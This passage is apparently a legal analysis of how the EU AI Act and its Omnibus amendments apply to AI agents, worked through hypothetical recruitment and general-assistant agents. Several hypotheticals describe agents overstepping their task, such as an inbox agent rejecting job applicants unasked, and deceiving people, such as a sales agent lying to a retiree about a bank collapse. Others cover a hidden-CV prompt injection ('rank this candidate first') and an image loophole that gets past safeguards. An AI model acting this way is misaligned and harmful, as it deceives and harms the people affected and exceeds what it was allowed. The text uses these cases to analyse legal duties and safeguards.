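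He argues more convincingly that a supplier must give only what the provider needs for a specific duty under the Act, and that the provider can ask for more when the supplier's component has a greater effect on the system's risks. Agent A's firm could reasonably request results on how the model treats CVs from different groups of applicants, but would struggle to justify making the same request of the calendar service.

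The original Act did not include Article 25 in its list of breaches with a set maximum fine. The Omnibus adds to that list the duties to help a new provider and to have written agreements. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of the two applies. The maximum is therefore €600 million for Agent B's company and €360,000 for Agent A's firm.

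The new fines apply to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator doesn't include a company that only supplies tools. So if the calendar service refuses to sign an agreement, an authority may be able to fine only Agent A's firm. The firm can best protect itself by choosing suppliers that will sign.

### Whether fixed roles suit agents

*Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet, published by the non-profit The Future Society, divides the tasks of governing agents among the Act's existing roles. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on the draft report, Staes-Polet gave the example of identifying risks. Model providers map broad ways in which harm can arise, system providers work out more specific scenarios, and deployers may only need to fill in a form.

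For Agent A, the model's maker might warn that hidden text in a document can change the model's behaviour. The firm would then test CVs with invisible instructions such as "rank this candidate first", and the employer would record where its applications come from. Staes-Polet thinks model providers bear a particular responsibility because they have the most expertise and resources.

*Regulating AI Agents*, which Oueslati also co-wrote, is more critical. In it, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between the model maker, agent provider and deployer. The model maker cannot foresee every risk that appears when someone connects the model to particular tools, while the deployer knows its workplace but not the model. They also note that some software companies in the United States have shifted risk management onto users who had little control over the product.

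Other critics doubt the categories themselves. CERRE (2025) finds that agents do not fit neatly into either the high-risk or the general-purpose category and that much of the risk now depends on how people deploy them. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* proposes different roles, including one for companies that fine-tune a model and another for those that build it into a product, drawing on principles such as control and foreseeability. A policy committee of the computing society ACM goes furthest. Gerhard Schimpf, one of the committee's authors, speaks of the need to "fundamentally rethink our approach" to governing agents in ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe*.

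The European Commission, by contrast, considers the existing definitions sufficient. Nannini and colleagues also work within them, though they acknowledge that agents are hard to fit into the Act's fixed roles. They advise providers to begin with a full list of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This list would also show which suppliers the provider needs a contract with.

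Extra roles would add little for Agent A, because one firm is already responsible for the whole product and the Omnibus strengthens that firm's claim to help from its suppliers.

Agent B exposes a gap in the Act. If an office manager asks it to tidy an inbox, it might find forty job applications, rank them and send rejections to the weakest twenty. Neither its provider nor the manager's employer decided to use it for recruitment. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) ill-suited to such cases, because the purpose emerges from the agent's behaviour and not from anyone's choice. The agent still has a provider and a deployer, but if it isn't high-risk, neither has the duties that would have protected the applicants. Rather than rename the roles, the law would have to require providers to block such actions, or deployers to restrict what a general assistant can access.

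### Agents that call other companies' agents

Many products contain several agents that divide up a task. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* distinguishes agents controlled by one provider from agents that interact across company boundaries. The first kind poses no special problem for the test above, since one company puts its name on the whole product.

Suppose instead that Agent A asks another company's agent to verify applicants' qualifications. Who answers for a mistake depends on who made the connection:

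- If Agent A's firm built it in, the outside agent is a component. The firm answers for the combined system and needs a written agreement with the other company.
- If an employer added it, the employer may have made a substantial modification and become the provider.
- If Agent A found the other agent by itself while working, there is probably no agreement at all. The firm would still be the provider, and it would have to explain why it allowed its agent to make such connections.

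Schnurr calls the last situation particularly difficult, because the outside company may not know that its service has become part of a high-risk system. The safest course for Agent A's firm is to let the agent contact only services on a fixed list, though this makes the agent less flexible.

Contracts do not solve every problem. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates the risk of an operation, another uses that score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set alarms on the ward. The vendor of the risk system releases an update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. This routine update is covered by the vendor's plan, but the other two systems now receive scores unlike those they were tested on, and the ward alarms may become less reliable. No vendor has made a substantial modification, so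 nobody has to reassess the combination.

The code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't fill this gap. Gardhouse and Oueslati write in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the code recognises risks that arise only when agents interact, but doesn't explain how to reduce them or whether model providers are responsible for them.

### Agents used only inside the firm that built them

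A company that builds an agent for its own staff is both the provider and the deployer. A bank that develops a recruitment agent and never sells it must still meet the high-risk requirements, because applicants face the same risks as they would with a purchased one.

Internal use makes more difference for models. Under Recital 97, the duties for general-purpose models don't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, the use doesn't affect people's rights, and the model is not one with systemic risk. This exception can also apply to a company that has changed somebody else's model enough to become a model provider itself.

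A manufacturer that runs its own model in an agent for sorting maintenance notes would probably qualify for the exemption. The bank would not, because its agent affects applicants' rights. Schnurr warns that companies can also lose the exemption gradually, for example when a back-office model begins to support a service for customers.

If Agent B's company lets its engineers work with an unreleased version of the agent, whether the exemption applies depends mainly on the agent's underlying model. If that model poses systemic risk, as the most capable ones do, the model duties apply even if the company keeps the agent in-house.

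## Rules for every agent: banned practices, disclosure and marking of output

Some duties apply to an agent whatever its risk class. Article 5 bans certain practices, Article 50 requires disclosure about AI systems and the material they produce, and Article 4 covers what staff know about AI. All three articles apply now.

A company should check the bans first, because an agent that meets the transparency rules can still be illegal. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a system that reads employees' emotions, which is unlawful even if the employees are told about it.

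### Manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation. An agent breaches it only if four things are true:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, which people don't consciously notice, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting somebody's behaviour, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision.
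3. The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result is significant harm to that person or to others, or such harm is reasonably likely.

Suppose an investment firm gives an AI sales agent a telephone line and a monthly target. The agent falsely tells a retired customer that her bank is about to collapse and that she must move her savings into the firm's fund within the hour. She moves the money and loses most of it. The lie is a deceptive technique, the false deadline keeps her from checking it, and the loss is significant, so the agent meets all four conditions of the ban.

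The ban would not apply if the agent had truthfully told her that a discount on fees would end on Friday and had sent her the terms. The discount might still persuade her, but recital 29 of the Act says that ordinary commercial practices such as lawful advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

The case is harder if nobody told the agent to lie. An agent trained to close sales may learn that false deadlines work. The firm could argue that it had no manipulative purpose, but this is a weak defence because an effect on behaviour is enough under the Act. Under recital 29, neither the provider nor the deployer needs to have intended the harm. The European Commission says in its Service Desk answer on agents that complying with this ban and the one on exploitation may require safeguards in an agent's design. For the sales agent, these could include test calls before release and a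 block on claims about deadlines that the firm has not confirmed. A firm that heard such lies in its recordings and let the agent carry on would find it very hard to defend itself.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the exploitation materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, but it doesn't require deception. A lender's agent could breach it by searching customers' messages for signs of unpaid rent and then pressing a ruinously expensive loan on them the night before an eviction, even if everything it wrote was true. An agent that found the same signs and offered more time to repay at no extra cost would not breach the ban, because it would be helping the customer.

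### Social scoring and emotion recognition

Social scoring means rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Article 5(1)(c) bans it if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The ban applies to private companies as well as governments.

Agent A does not breach the ban by comparing applicants' qualifications with a job description. But an employer might tell an agent with a browser to find out whatever it can about each candidate. If the agent collects years of posts about family quarrels and unpaid bills, works out a "reliability" score and drops the lowest scorers, the employer would risk breaching the ban, even without planning a scoring system, because the data comes from a part of life that has little to do with the job.

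Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The ban therefore covers an agent that listens to an employee's voice for signs of stress, but probably not one that judges the mood of an employee's email from its wording. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices count recruitment as part of the workplace, so Agent A must not rate how nervous applicants look in a video interview.

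If a call centre's agent listens for anger in customers' voices, the ban does not apply, but Article 50(3) requires the call centre to tell the customers. If the agent also listens for anger in the voices of staff on the same calls, the call centre breaks the law. To prevent this, the provider would have to separate the two sides of the conversation.

The other original bans concern predicting crimes from a person's profile, using biometric data to sort people by sensitive traits such as religion, live facial recognition by the police, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures. Only the last is a likely problem for a general assistant, because a browsing agent could easily collect thousands of pictures of faces from websites if its user asked.

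### The bans on intimate deepfakes and child abuse material

Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, with exceptions where national law allows the activity, for instance in criminal investigations or safety tests.

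A provider can breach either ban in two ways, according to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union. The simpler way is to sell a system intended for making such material. A provider that never intended this can also be in breach, if two conditions are met:

- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of using the system, without significant technical modification.
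- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that result and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Recital 12 of the Omnibus explains that safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it, even when users try known ways around them. The recital's examples include cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse. What is reasonable also depends on how the provider releases the system, because a company that runs its agent as an online service can watch for misuse, while one that has published its model for download has much less control.

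Suppose testers find that Agent B, which can edit photographs, will undress a colleague in a photo whenever they call the result a medical illustration. The outcome is now foreseeable and reproducible. One image that slipped through should not put Agent B's company in breach if it has good filters and quickly closes the loophole, but the company probably is in breach if it knows about the loophole and does nothing.

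It is less clear whether the ban applies if Agent B uploads the photograph to a "nudification" website and downloads the result instead of making the image itself. The ban concerns a system that "generates or manipulates" the material, which describes the website better than the agent. But a system's capabilities also count under the test, and from the victim's point of view the agent produced the image. Blocking such websites takes little effort, so the company would be foolish to rely on the narrower reading that the ban covers only the website.

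A deployer breaches these bans only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. Accidental output is not a breach, and a business may use an image generator with weak safeguards for lawful work. A private person who uses AI to make a nude image from a neighbour's photograph has no deployer duties but may be criminally liable.

### The four transparency duties

Article 50 divides its duties between providers and deployers. One agent can be subject to several of them at once.

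| Duty | Who has it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with AI | Provider | Agent A identifies itself in emails to applicants |
| Mark generated content so that software can detect it | Provider | Agent B's reports carry a hidden mark |
| Tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | A call centre tells customers that software analyses their voices |
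| Label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest | Deployer | A company labels an invented photograph in its advertisement |

The main guidance on these duties is the guidelines that the Commission published on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duties began. The Commission formally approved only a draft that day, and the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains that the guidelines would apply only once the Commission had formally adopted them in every language. This makes little practical difference because the guidelines are not binding.

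The European Commission also confirms in the guidelines that the exemption for older high-risk systems does not cover these duties, so a version of Agent A sold in 2025 must still identify itself.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

The duty in Article 50(1) applies when four conditions are met: the system is an AI system, it is intended to interact, the interaction is direct, and it is with a human being. The Slovenian regulator, AKOS, uses the same four conditions in *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, which is an early sign that national authorities will follow the Commission's reading.

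The disclosure duty covers any agent that can interact with the person instructing it or with anyone else it meets during a task. The provider often can't know in advance who those people will be. When it can't, the guidelines expect it to build the agent to identify itself as AI wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. The agent must also do so when someone asks whether it is a machine.

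The European Commission says that agents must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting. This is sensible, since a hotel needs to know who is making a booking, but the Act does not clearly require it. Article 50(1) only requires that people be informed that they are interacting with an AI system, so a court might decide that the Commission has added a duty. Disclosure could also cause problems for users with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as somebody asking about a flat while hiding from a violent partner.

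One clear notice before the first exchange is usually enough. A line in the terms and conditions, a hidden watermark, the word "assistant" or a general statement that a website uses AI does not suffice. The guidelines call for reminders where people are more vulnerable or more easily misled, for example with AI companions or financial advice. They also call for agents to identify themselves to their own users at key steps, such as when they ask for authorisation or report a result. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* says this means an agent must restate at those steps whom it is acting for. The guidelines' wording is narrower, and the user presumably already knows whom the agent is acting for.

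Providers don't have to tell people they are dealing with an AI system if that is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission reads this exception strictly. The provider first works out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside the target group, and then whether an average member of that audience would realise it is AI. There should be "almost no doubt left" that they would. If children, elderly people or others who may find it less obvious can use the system, the provider can't rely on the exception.

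For Agent A, the answer differs between recruiters and applicants. A trained recruiter who opens the agent at work knows what it is, and the guidelines list assistants for AI-literate staff among the obvious cases. An applicant who receives a friendly email about an interview may well think a person wrote it. Agent B is on sale to the general public, so its company should simply put a notice on the screen.

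The law also exempts systems that it authorises to detect or investigate crime, such as an undercover agent in an online investigation. A police chatbot that the public can use to report crimes must still identify itself.

### Marking output for machines to read

Under Article 50(2), providers must mark generated or altered text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. They must also provide a way to detect the marks, so that readers can check for hidden ones. The marks can be watermarks (patterns hidden in the content), metadata attached to a file, or a combination of methods. The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other providers' systems, as far as technically feasible.

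Only content that people are meant to see needs a mark, so an agent's internal reasoning, web requests and clicks do not need one. The European Commission also exempts spelling corrections, translations, transcriptions and other edits that do not change the meaning.

Agent A's tasks fall on both sides of these distinctions. Ranking existing CVs and copying degrees and dates into a table create no new content. Writing a summary of each candidate does, because the guidelines name summaries as something that providers must mark. The exemption for some output that stays inside a business is unlikely to cover a description of a job applicant, because it applies only to strictly technical material, such as engineering designs.

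Agent A's firm may rely on marks that its model supplier adds, but the firm remains responsible if they don't work. It should test whether the marks are still there after the agent has put the text into a PDF or an email.

### An agent that emails or phones a stranger

Suppose a user asks Agent B to book a table for twelve, and it phones a small restaurant. The owner never chose to deal with an agent and has no screen to show a notice, so the agent should begin by saying that it is an AI and whom it is calling for. Playing a special tone at the start would not be enough by itself.

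Agent B's synthetic voice is also generated audio, which normally needs a mark. The guidelines allow an exception for content that people hear immediately and nobody records, if marking is not technically feasible and the listener knows that the content comes from an AI. The spoken introduction would meet the last condition. If the company records the agent's calls, it can't use the exception.

An email needs a visible notice, and the European Commission suggests a label at the top. The text also needs a machine-readable mark, which is difficult to add to a three-sentence message because text watermarks usually depend on patterns across many words. Metadata in the email would be easier to add, but it disappears when someone copies the text into another document. The guidelines take the technical limits of each type of content into account, but they exempt only very short outputs such as single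 words and captions.

No notice is necessary if a person has properly reviewed the message and sent it as the real correspondent. It is not enough that a person could have reviewed it. A recruiter who reads and corrects Agent A's draft before sending it is the real correspondent, so the applicant needs no notice. If she clicks "approve all" on forty rejections without opening them, Agent A should probably identify itself in every one.

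A user may also want to remove the notice, for example by telling Agent B to write as though it were her. The provider has to ensure that people learn they are dealing with an AI, whoever uses the agent, so Agent B's company should not let users switch off the notice by instruction.

### An agent that posts online

A property company uses Agent B to run its social media account. The agent writes posts, makes pictures and answers comments. The guidelines list social network bots among the systems that must identify themselves, so the account should make clear that an AI is replying. The company that provides Agent B has to add machine-readable marks to the posts and pictures, and the property company, as the deployer, may have to add visible labels.

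Text needs a label if the company publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission interprets "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public health, and economic or cultural developments that people may debate. A post about the town council's new rent rules would need a label, but an ordinary description of a flat would not, unless it made claims about something like safety or sustainability.

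The label is unnecessary if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer has to know the subject and at least check the facts, and the name or function and contact details of whoever is responsible should be easy to find. An agent that posts on its own can't meet these conditions. If an employee approves the post about rents and Agent B then changes its substance while rewriting it to fit the platform's length limit, the post needs a label despite the earlier review.

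Pictures, audio and video need a label if they are deepfakes, meaning generated or altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, even if nobody intends to deceive. An image that makes a flat look brighter and larger than it is could count, since the guidelines include product pictures that mislead about a product's appearance. The guidelines also treat people and events that could plausibly exist as "existing", so a photorealistic image of an invented family may need a label too. This reading stretches the Act's wording but suits its purpose, because viewers can't tell the invented people from real ones.

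For works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, the deployer can place the label where it doesn't spoil the work. The deployer can't rely on the hidden mark in any of these cases, because people must be able to notice the label without special software.

The European Commission considers a company outside the EU to be covered if it posts deepfakes on the open internet, because the company can foresee that people in the EU will see them. A private person who posts a deepfake for personal reasons doesn't have to label it, but the provider of the AI tool that made it must still mark it.

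### An agent that writes code

Source code does not need to be marked, and neither do configuration files and comments that form an integral part of the code. The exemption probably does not cover a separate user manual, which is ordinary text for people to read.

The guidelines treat it as obvious that a coding agent is an AI if its provider offers it only to professional developers, so the agent doesn't have to tell them. Agent B also writes code, but anyone can buy it, so its company can't rely on this exception.

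A coding agent may also deal with people other than its user. For example, it may find a fault in an open-source program and submit a correction with a message explaining the change. The volunteers who maintain the program have to read the message and may reply with questions. They are in the same position as the restaurant owner, so the agent should identify itself to them even if its user is a professional.

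### An agent that deals only with other agents

Agent A could ask another company's agent to confirm an applicant's degree. If the two exchange data and no person is meant to see the exchange, Article 50 does not require either agent to identify itself or mark its messages.

The exemption no longer applies once a person is involved. If the other agent calls a university registrar, it must say that it is an AI. If it writes a report that Agent A passes on to the recruiter, the report must be marked as AI-generated. The European Commission also expects Agent A to identify itself to the recruiter at key steps when it relies on another agent's output.

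An agent often can't tell whether a clerk, software or both will read an email it sends to, for example, a university's admissions inbox. It can identify itself as an AI every time by adding one sentence, which software can ignore.

### Whether the guidelines overlook agents

Nair (2026) argues in *The EU Published Three Transparency Documents in Six Weeks*, an article on the news site Forkast, that the Commission wrote its guidance for chatbots and image generators. The three documents are the guidelines, the code of practice on AI-generated content and the Commission's opinion on that code. According to the article's headline, none of them mentions agents.

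This is wrong about the guidelines, which discuss agents in about ten paragraphs, including one long paragraph on when agents must identify themselves and another on which of their actions need a mark. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen also mentions AI agents by name in the European Commission's press release on the guidelines, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Nair counts thirteen days until the rules apply, which suggests she wrote the article on the day the guidelines came out.

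Nair also describes an agent that researches a topic in five sources, drafts a document and submits it to another company's platform. The guidelines mostly establish where disclosure belongs in this chain, although she says they don't explain it. The research needs no mark, the finished document does, and the agent must identify itself if a person at the platform is reasonably likely to deal with it.

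But the guidelines leave some practical questions open. They don't specify how likely human contact must be before it is "reasonably likely". They suggest that agents could prove their identity with verifiable electronic credentials, but only "to the extent feasible". They also don't explain what an agent should do when it fills in a web form that has no space for a notice. Agent B could put the notice in the first line of a complaint, but not if the form accepts only a name and a date. These gaps are much smaller than the one that Nair describes.

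### The code of practice on AI-generated content

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content came out on 10 June 2026. Independent experts drafted it with input from hundreds of interested parties, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate. It is separate from the code for general-purpose models.

The law firm Covington pointed out, when the code was still a draft, that it covers only marking by providers and labelling by deployers. It does not help with the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, which matters most for an agent that writes to strangers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* state that providers can choose suitable measures for that duty themselves, taking the guidelines into account.

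Both providers and deployers can sign the code. Authorities will then focus on whether a signatory has followed it, and may lower a fine in light of the signatory's efforts. A signatory can opt out of particular sections, but it loses the benefit of signing for the duties those sections cover.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies. The European Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the code's, point by point, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. For a firm as small as Agent A's, signing would probably be less work than defending its own method, particularly if its model supplier has signed and already adds suitable marks.

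### The weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Omnibus reduced this to a duty to take measures that support AI literacy, and the amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union adds that companies need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. Lawmakers relaxed the duty because they thought it did not suit every company and especially burdened smaller ones.

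The duty still covers everyone who operates or uses an AI system on a company's behalf, including contractors. The measures should reflect what these people already know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect. The Commission must publish practical examples, and the AI Board must recommend common objectives.

An employer that uses Agent A could give its recruiters a short course on how the ranking works, which mistakes it tends to make and when to overrule it. A business that gives its staff Agent B should probably also cover what the agent may open, send and buy without approval. Under the old wording, an authority could have asked whether the recruiters had learned enough, but now it can ask little more than whether the employer made a suitable effort. It will therefore be hard to fault a company that does the bare minimum.

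Training also matters under Article 50, because a provider can treat an internal assistant as obviously artificial only if the staff who use it are properly trained and know that they are dealing with AI. An employer that builds its own recruitment agent and skips the training should put a notice on the screen.

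## Deciding whether an agent is high-risk

The Act's bans and transparency duties apply to agents of every risk class, but its heaviest duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply only to agents that are high-risk under Article 6. The provider has to classify its agent before release, and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act for most AI systems) can check the classification.

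An agent can be high-risk because of product-safety law or because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Article 6(3) exempts some agents with an Annex III use, but never one that profiles people. Companies may sell and use high-risk agents if they meet the requirements.

The most detailed guidance on classification is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The consultation ran until 23 July, according to the Commission's Service Desk page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines still appeared to be a draft in early December, so a company should check for a final text before relying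 on any single example.

### Agents in regulated products

An agent is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. These laws cover products such as lifts, toys, medical devices, pressure equipment and gas appliances. The European Commission notes that an agent can meet these conditions even if it is added to the product through a software update or runs as a remote service.

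A part counts as a safety component if it has a safety function, or if its failure would endanger property or people's health and safety. The Omnibus narrowed the first condition, and under the new wording in the Official Journal of the European Union, a part has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such dangers. Recital 7 excludes AI that only assists users, improves performance, automates tasks or adds convenience.

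This change is of limited help to providers, because a part with no safety function can still qualify as a safety component if its failure would be dangerous. In one of the European Commission's examples, an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if a malfunction could start a fire, cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. A system that only adjusts the heating to the household's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result of a malfunction is discomfort or a higher bill.

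Suppose a lift manufacturer connects two agents to its lifts. One answers technicians' questions about spare parts, and its mistakes waste time. The other shortens the door-closing time during rush hour, and its mistakes could trap a passenger's arm. The door agent is a safety component, even though its purpose is to move people faster. The manufacturer should also check this classification against Article 6(1a), a new provision that narrows the term from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

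The condition about outside assessment is slightly confusing because some product laws let a manufacturer do the assessment itself if it follows harmonised standards. The European Commission's view is that taking this option does not change whether the AI in the product is high-risk. Lawmakers confirm in recital 20 of the Omnibus that the option remains available when the AI is high-risk. A toy manufacturer can therefore assess its toy without an outside body even if the toy contains a high-risk AI system.

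The Omnibus changed the rules for AI in machinery. An AI system that stops a factory robot when somebody walks into its cell can still be high-risk, but its detailed requirements will come from the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission has to add those requirements to the regulation so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

Neither Agent A nor Agent B is a regulated product or a safety component of one, so their class depends on Annex III.

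### The listed uses in Annex III

Annex III covers eight areas and names particular uses in each.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Inferring emotions from faces or voices |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| Education | Deciding on admissions, evaluating learning outcomes |
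| Employment | Ranking applicants, monitoring workers' performance |
| Essential services | Judging creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Helping to examine visa and asylum applications |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, influencing the outcome of an election |

An agent can work in one of these areas without being high-risk. The European Commission gives examples from employment. A tool that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements falls outside Annex III because it doesn't recruit or select anybody. An agent that helps jobseekers adapt their CVs is also outside Annex III, since they control it and the employer never sees its recommendations. But an agent that chooses which social media users see a job advertisement can be high-risk, because people who never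 see the advertisement can't apply.

The provider's intended purpose decides whether an agent has a listed use. The Act distinguishes this from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the provider did not intend but could have predicted. Suppose a firm sells an agent solely for translating letters, and a landlord uses it to guess from tenants' letters who will fall behind with the rent. Even if the firm could have predicted this, the translation agent it sells does not become high-risk. But the landlord may become the provider of a high-risk system by giving the agent this new purpose.

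Agent A has a listed use because its firm sells it for ranking job applicants. One of the European Commission's examples is a nearly identical tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and gives recruiters a list such as the "top 5 candidates". That tool is high-risk even though the recruiters can overrule it, because its ranking is a primary input for their decision.

### The four exceptions

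An agent with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3). These exceptions are not available to safety components and other systems that are high-risk under product law. In recruitment, they could cover the following agents:

- Narrow procedural task: an agent that finds interview times in the calendars of recruiters and applicants.
- Improving finished human work: an agent that makes a recruiter's written assessment clearer without changing its conclusion.
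- Detecting patterns in past decisions: an agent that looks for signs of bias in anonymised records of earlier hiring.
- Preparatory task: an agent that organises the contents of CVs in a database for recruiters to search.

An agent needs to meet only one of the conditions to be exempt, and its provider does not also have to prove that it poses little risk. But the European Commission interprets the conditions narrowly, because an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Sorting school applications by year group is a procedural task, so it can be exempt. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" is not exempt, because it is a judgement that affects what the official reads. A recommendation about a particular person also cannot count as preparatory.

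It is difficult to decide whether an agent that writes summaries is high-risk. The Commission would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, provided that the official also reviews the relevant information in the reports. By analogy, an agent that neutrally summarises CVs could be exempt if the recruiter also reads the CVs. Many recruiters will read only the summary to save time. If it leaves out an applicant's most relevant job, the agent has influenced the outcome. A provider that relies on this exception should at least instruct recruiters to read the original CVs and make them easy to open from the summary.

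Providers that use an exception must write down their reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission expects the written assessment to describe the system's intended purpose, identify the Annex III use and the exception, and explain why the system does not profile anybody. Authorities can ask for this assessment, order a provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine providers that misclassified a system to avoid those rules.

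### Why profiling rules out the exceptions

The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law. A system profiles people if it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something personal about them, such as their performance at work, finances, health, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it doesn't have to involve a prediction or a judgement. A system with an Annex III use is always high-risk if it profiles people.

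Agent A reads CVs to judge how well each applicant would do a job, which is profiling. Its firm therefore can't use any of the exceptions, even if it could persuade an authority that a ranking is only preparation for the recruiter's choice.

A hiring tool can be high-risk because it profiles people other than the applicants. The European Commission describes a tool that compares a company's current hiring decisions with its past ones to find inconsistencies. The tool also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. This is profiling, so the tool is high-risk even though it could otherwise fit the exception for detecting patterns.

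Agent A's firm could sell some of the agent's features separately. A product that only books interviews would be exempt, as would one that only confirms to applicants that their CV has arrived. Checking an official register to see whether an applicant belongs to the bar is also exempt if the answer is simply "confirmed" or "not confirmed". But the firm would have to give up the ranking, which is probably why customers buy the agent.

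### Human approval does not change the class

Having a recruiter approve every invitation does not make Agent A low-risk, according to the European Commission. Approval doesn't change what the agent is for, so it doesn't affect whether the agent has a listed use. Human oversight is also one of the duties for high-risk systems, and it would be odd if fulfilling that duty exempted a provider from all the others.

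Human involvement counts in this decision only as evidence that an agent's task is narrow enough for an exception. In one of the Commission's examples, a system records and summarises a conversation between an official and a benefits applicant. The system is exempt if the official took part in the conversation and can check the summary, because the system then only supports the decision. An official who had never met the applicant would depend on the summary much more.

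This strict approach seems right for agents. A recruiter with a ranked list of 400 applicants will look closely at the top, and the people at the bottom may never get a human review. If having a person click "approve" were enough to take an agent out of the high-risk class, almost every provider would add that step.

### A chain of three agents

Suppose an employer buys a recruitment product with three agents. An inbox agent collects applications and converts the CVs into plain text. A filing agent copies degrees, dates and job titles into a table. A scoring agent reads the table and gives each applicant a mark out of 100. Only the scoring agent evaluates applicants. If a company sold the other two separately for general record-keeping, both could be exempt.

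The three agents together form one high-risk system. The European Commission assesses linked AI systems as a whole if their combined purpose or output materially influences a decision about an individual. Otherwise a provider could avoid the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. The Commission expressly applies this approach to agents that work through linked actions towards a high-risk purpose.

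The approach also accounts for errors that pass from one agent to another. If the filing agent fails to recognise foreign degrees and leaves them out of the table, the scoring agent will give those applicants low marks, and even a careful check of the scoring agent alone would miss the problem.

A fourth agent that books interviews with the people the recruiter has chosen would qualify for an exception if it is separable from the other agents and contributes nothing to the choice. If the employer removed the scoring agent and marked the applications by hand, the inbox and filing agents could probably qualify too.

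One sentence in the draft goes further and denies the exceptions to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whether or not the system affects a decision. Read literally, this would make the booking agent high-risk just because it works alongside other agents. The sentence is probably careless drafting, because it contradicts the Commission's explanation of separable parts and gives the wrong paragraph number for it. The Commission should correct it in the final version, since almost every useful agent connects to other systems.

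### General-purpose agents and Agent B

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that companies regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because people can use them for almost anything. The European Commission treats such a tool as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Otherwise, the Commission counts those uses as part of the tool's intended purpose.

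Agent B is therefore high-risk if its advertising promotes the shortlisting that its terms of service forbid. If the advertising only promised help with "any task", Agent B would probably still be high-risk, because the company would have stated the restriction only in its terms.

It is less clear how much work this would create. For credit-scoring tools that also have other purposes, the European Commission would check compliance only for the high-risk purpose. If the same applies to Agent B, its company would not have to assess how the agent books flights. But the company would still have to show that the agent is fit to rank applicants, mark exams, assess borrowers and perform every other Annex III use it had not excluded. Hardly any provider could do this for a general assistant, so in practice the Commission's approach makes providers exclude such uses.

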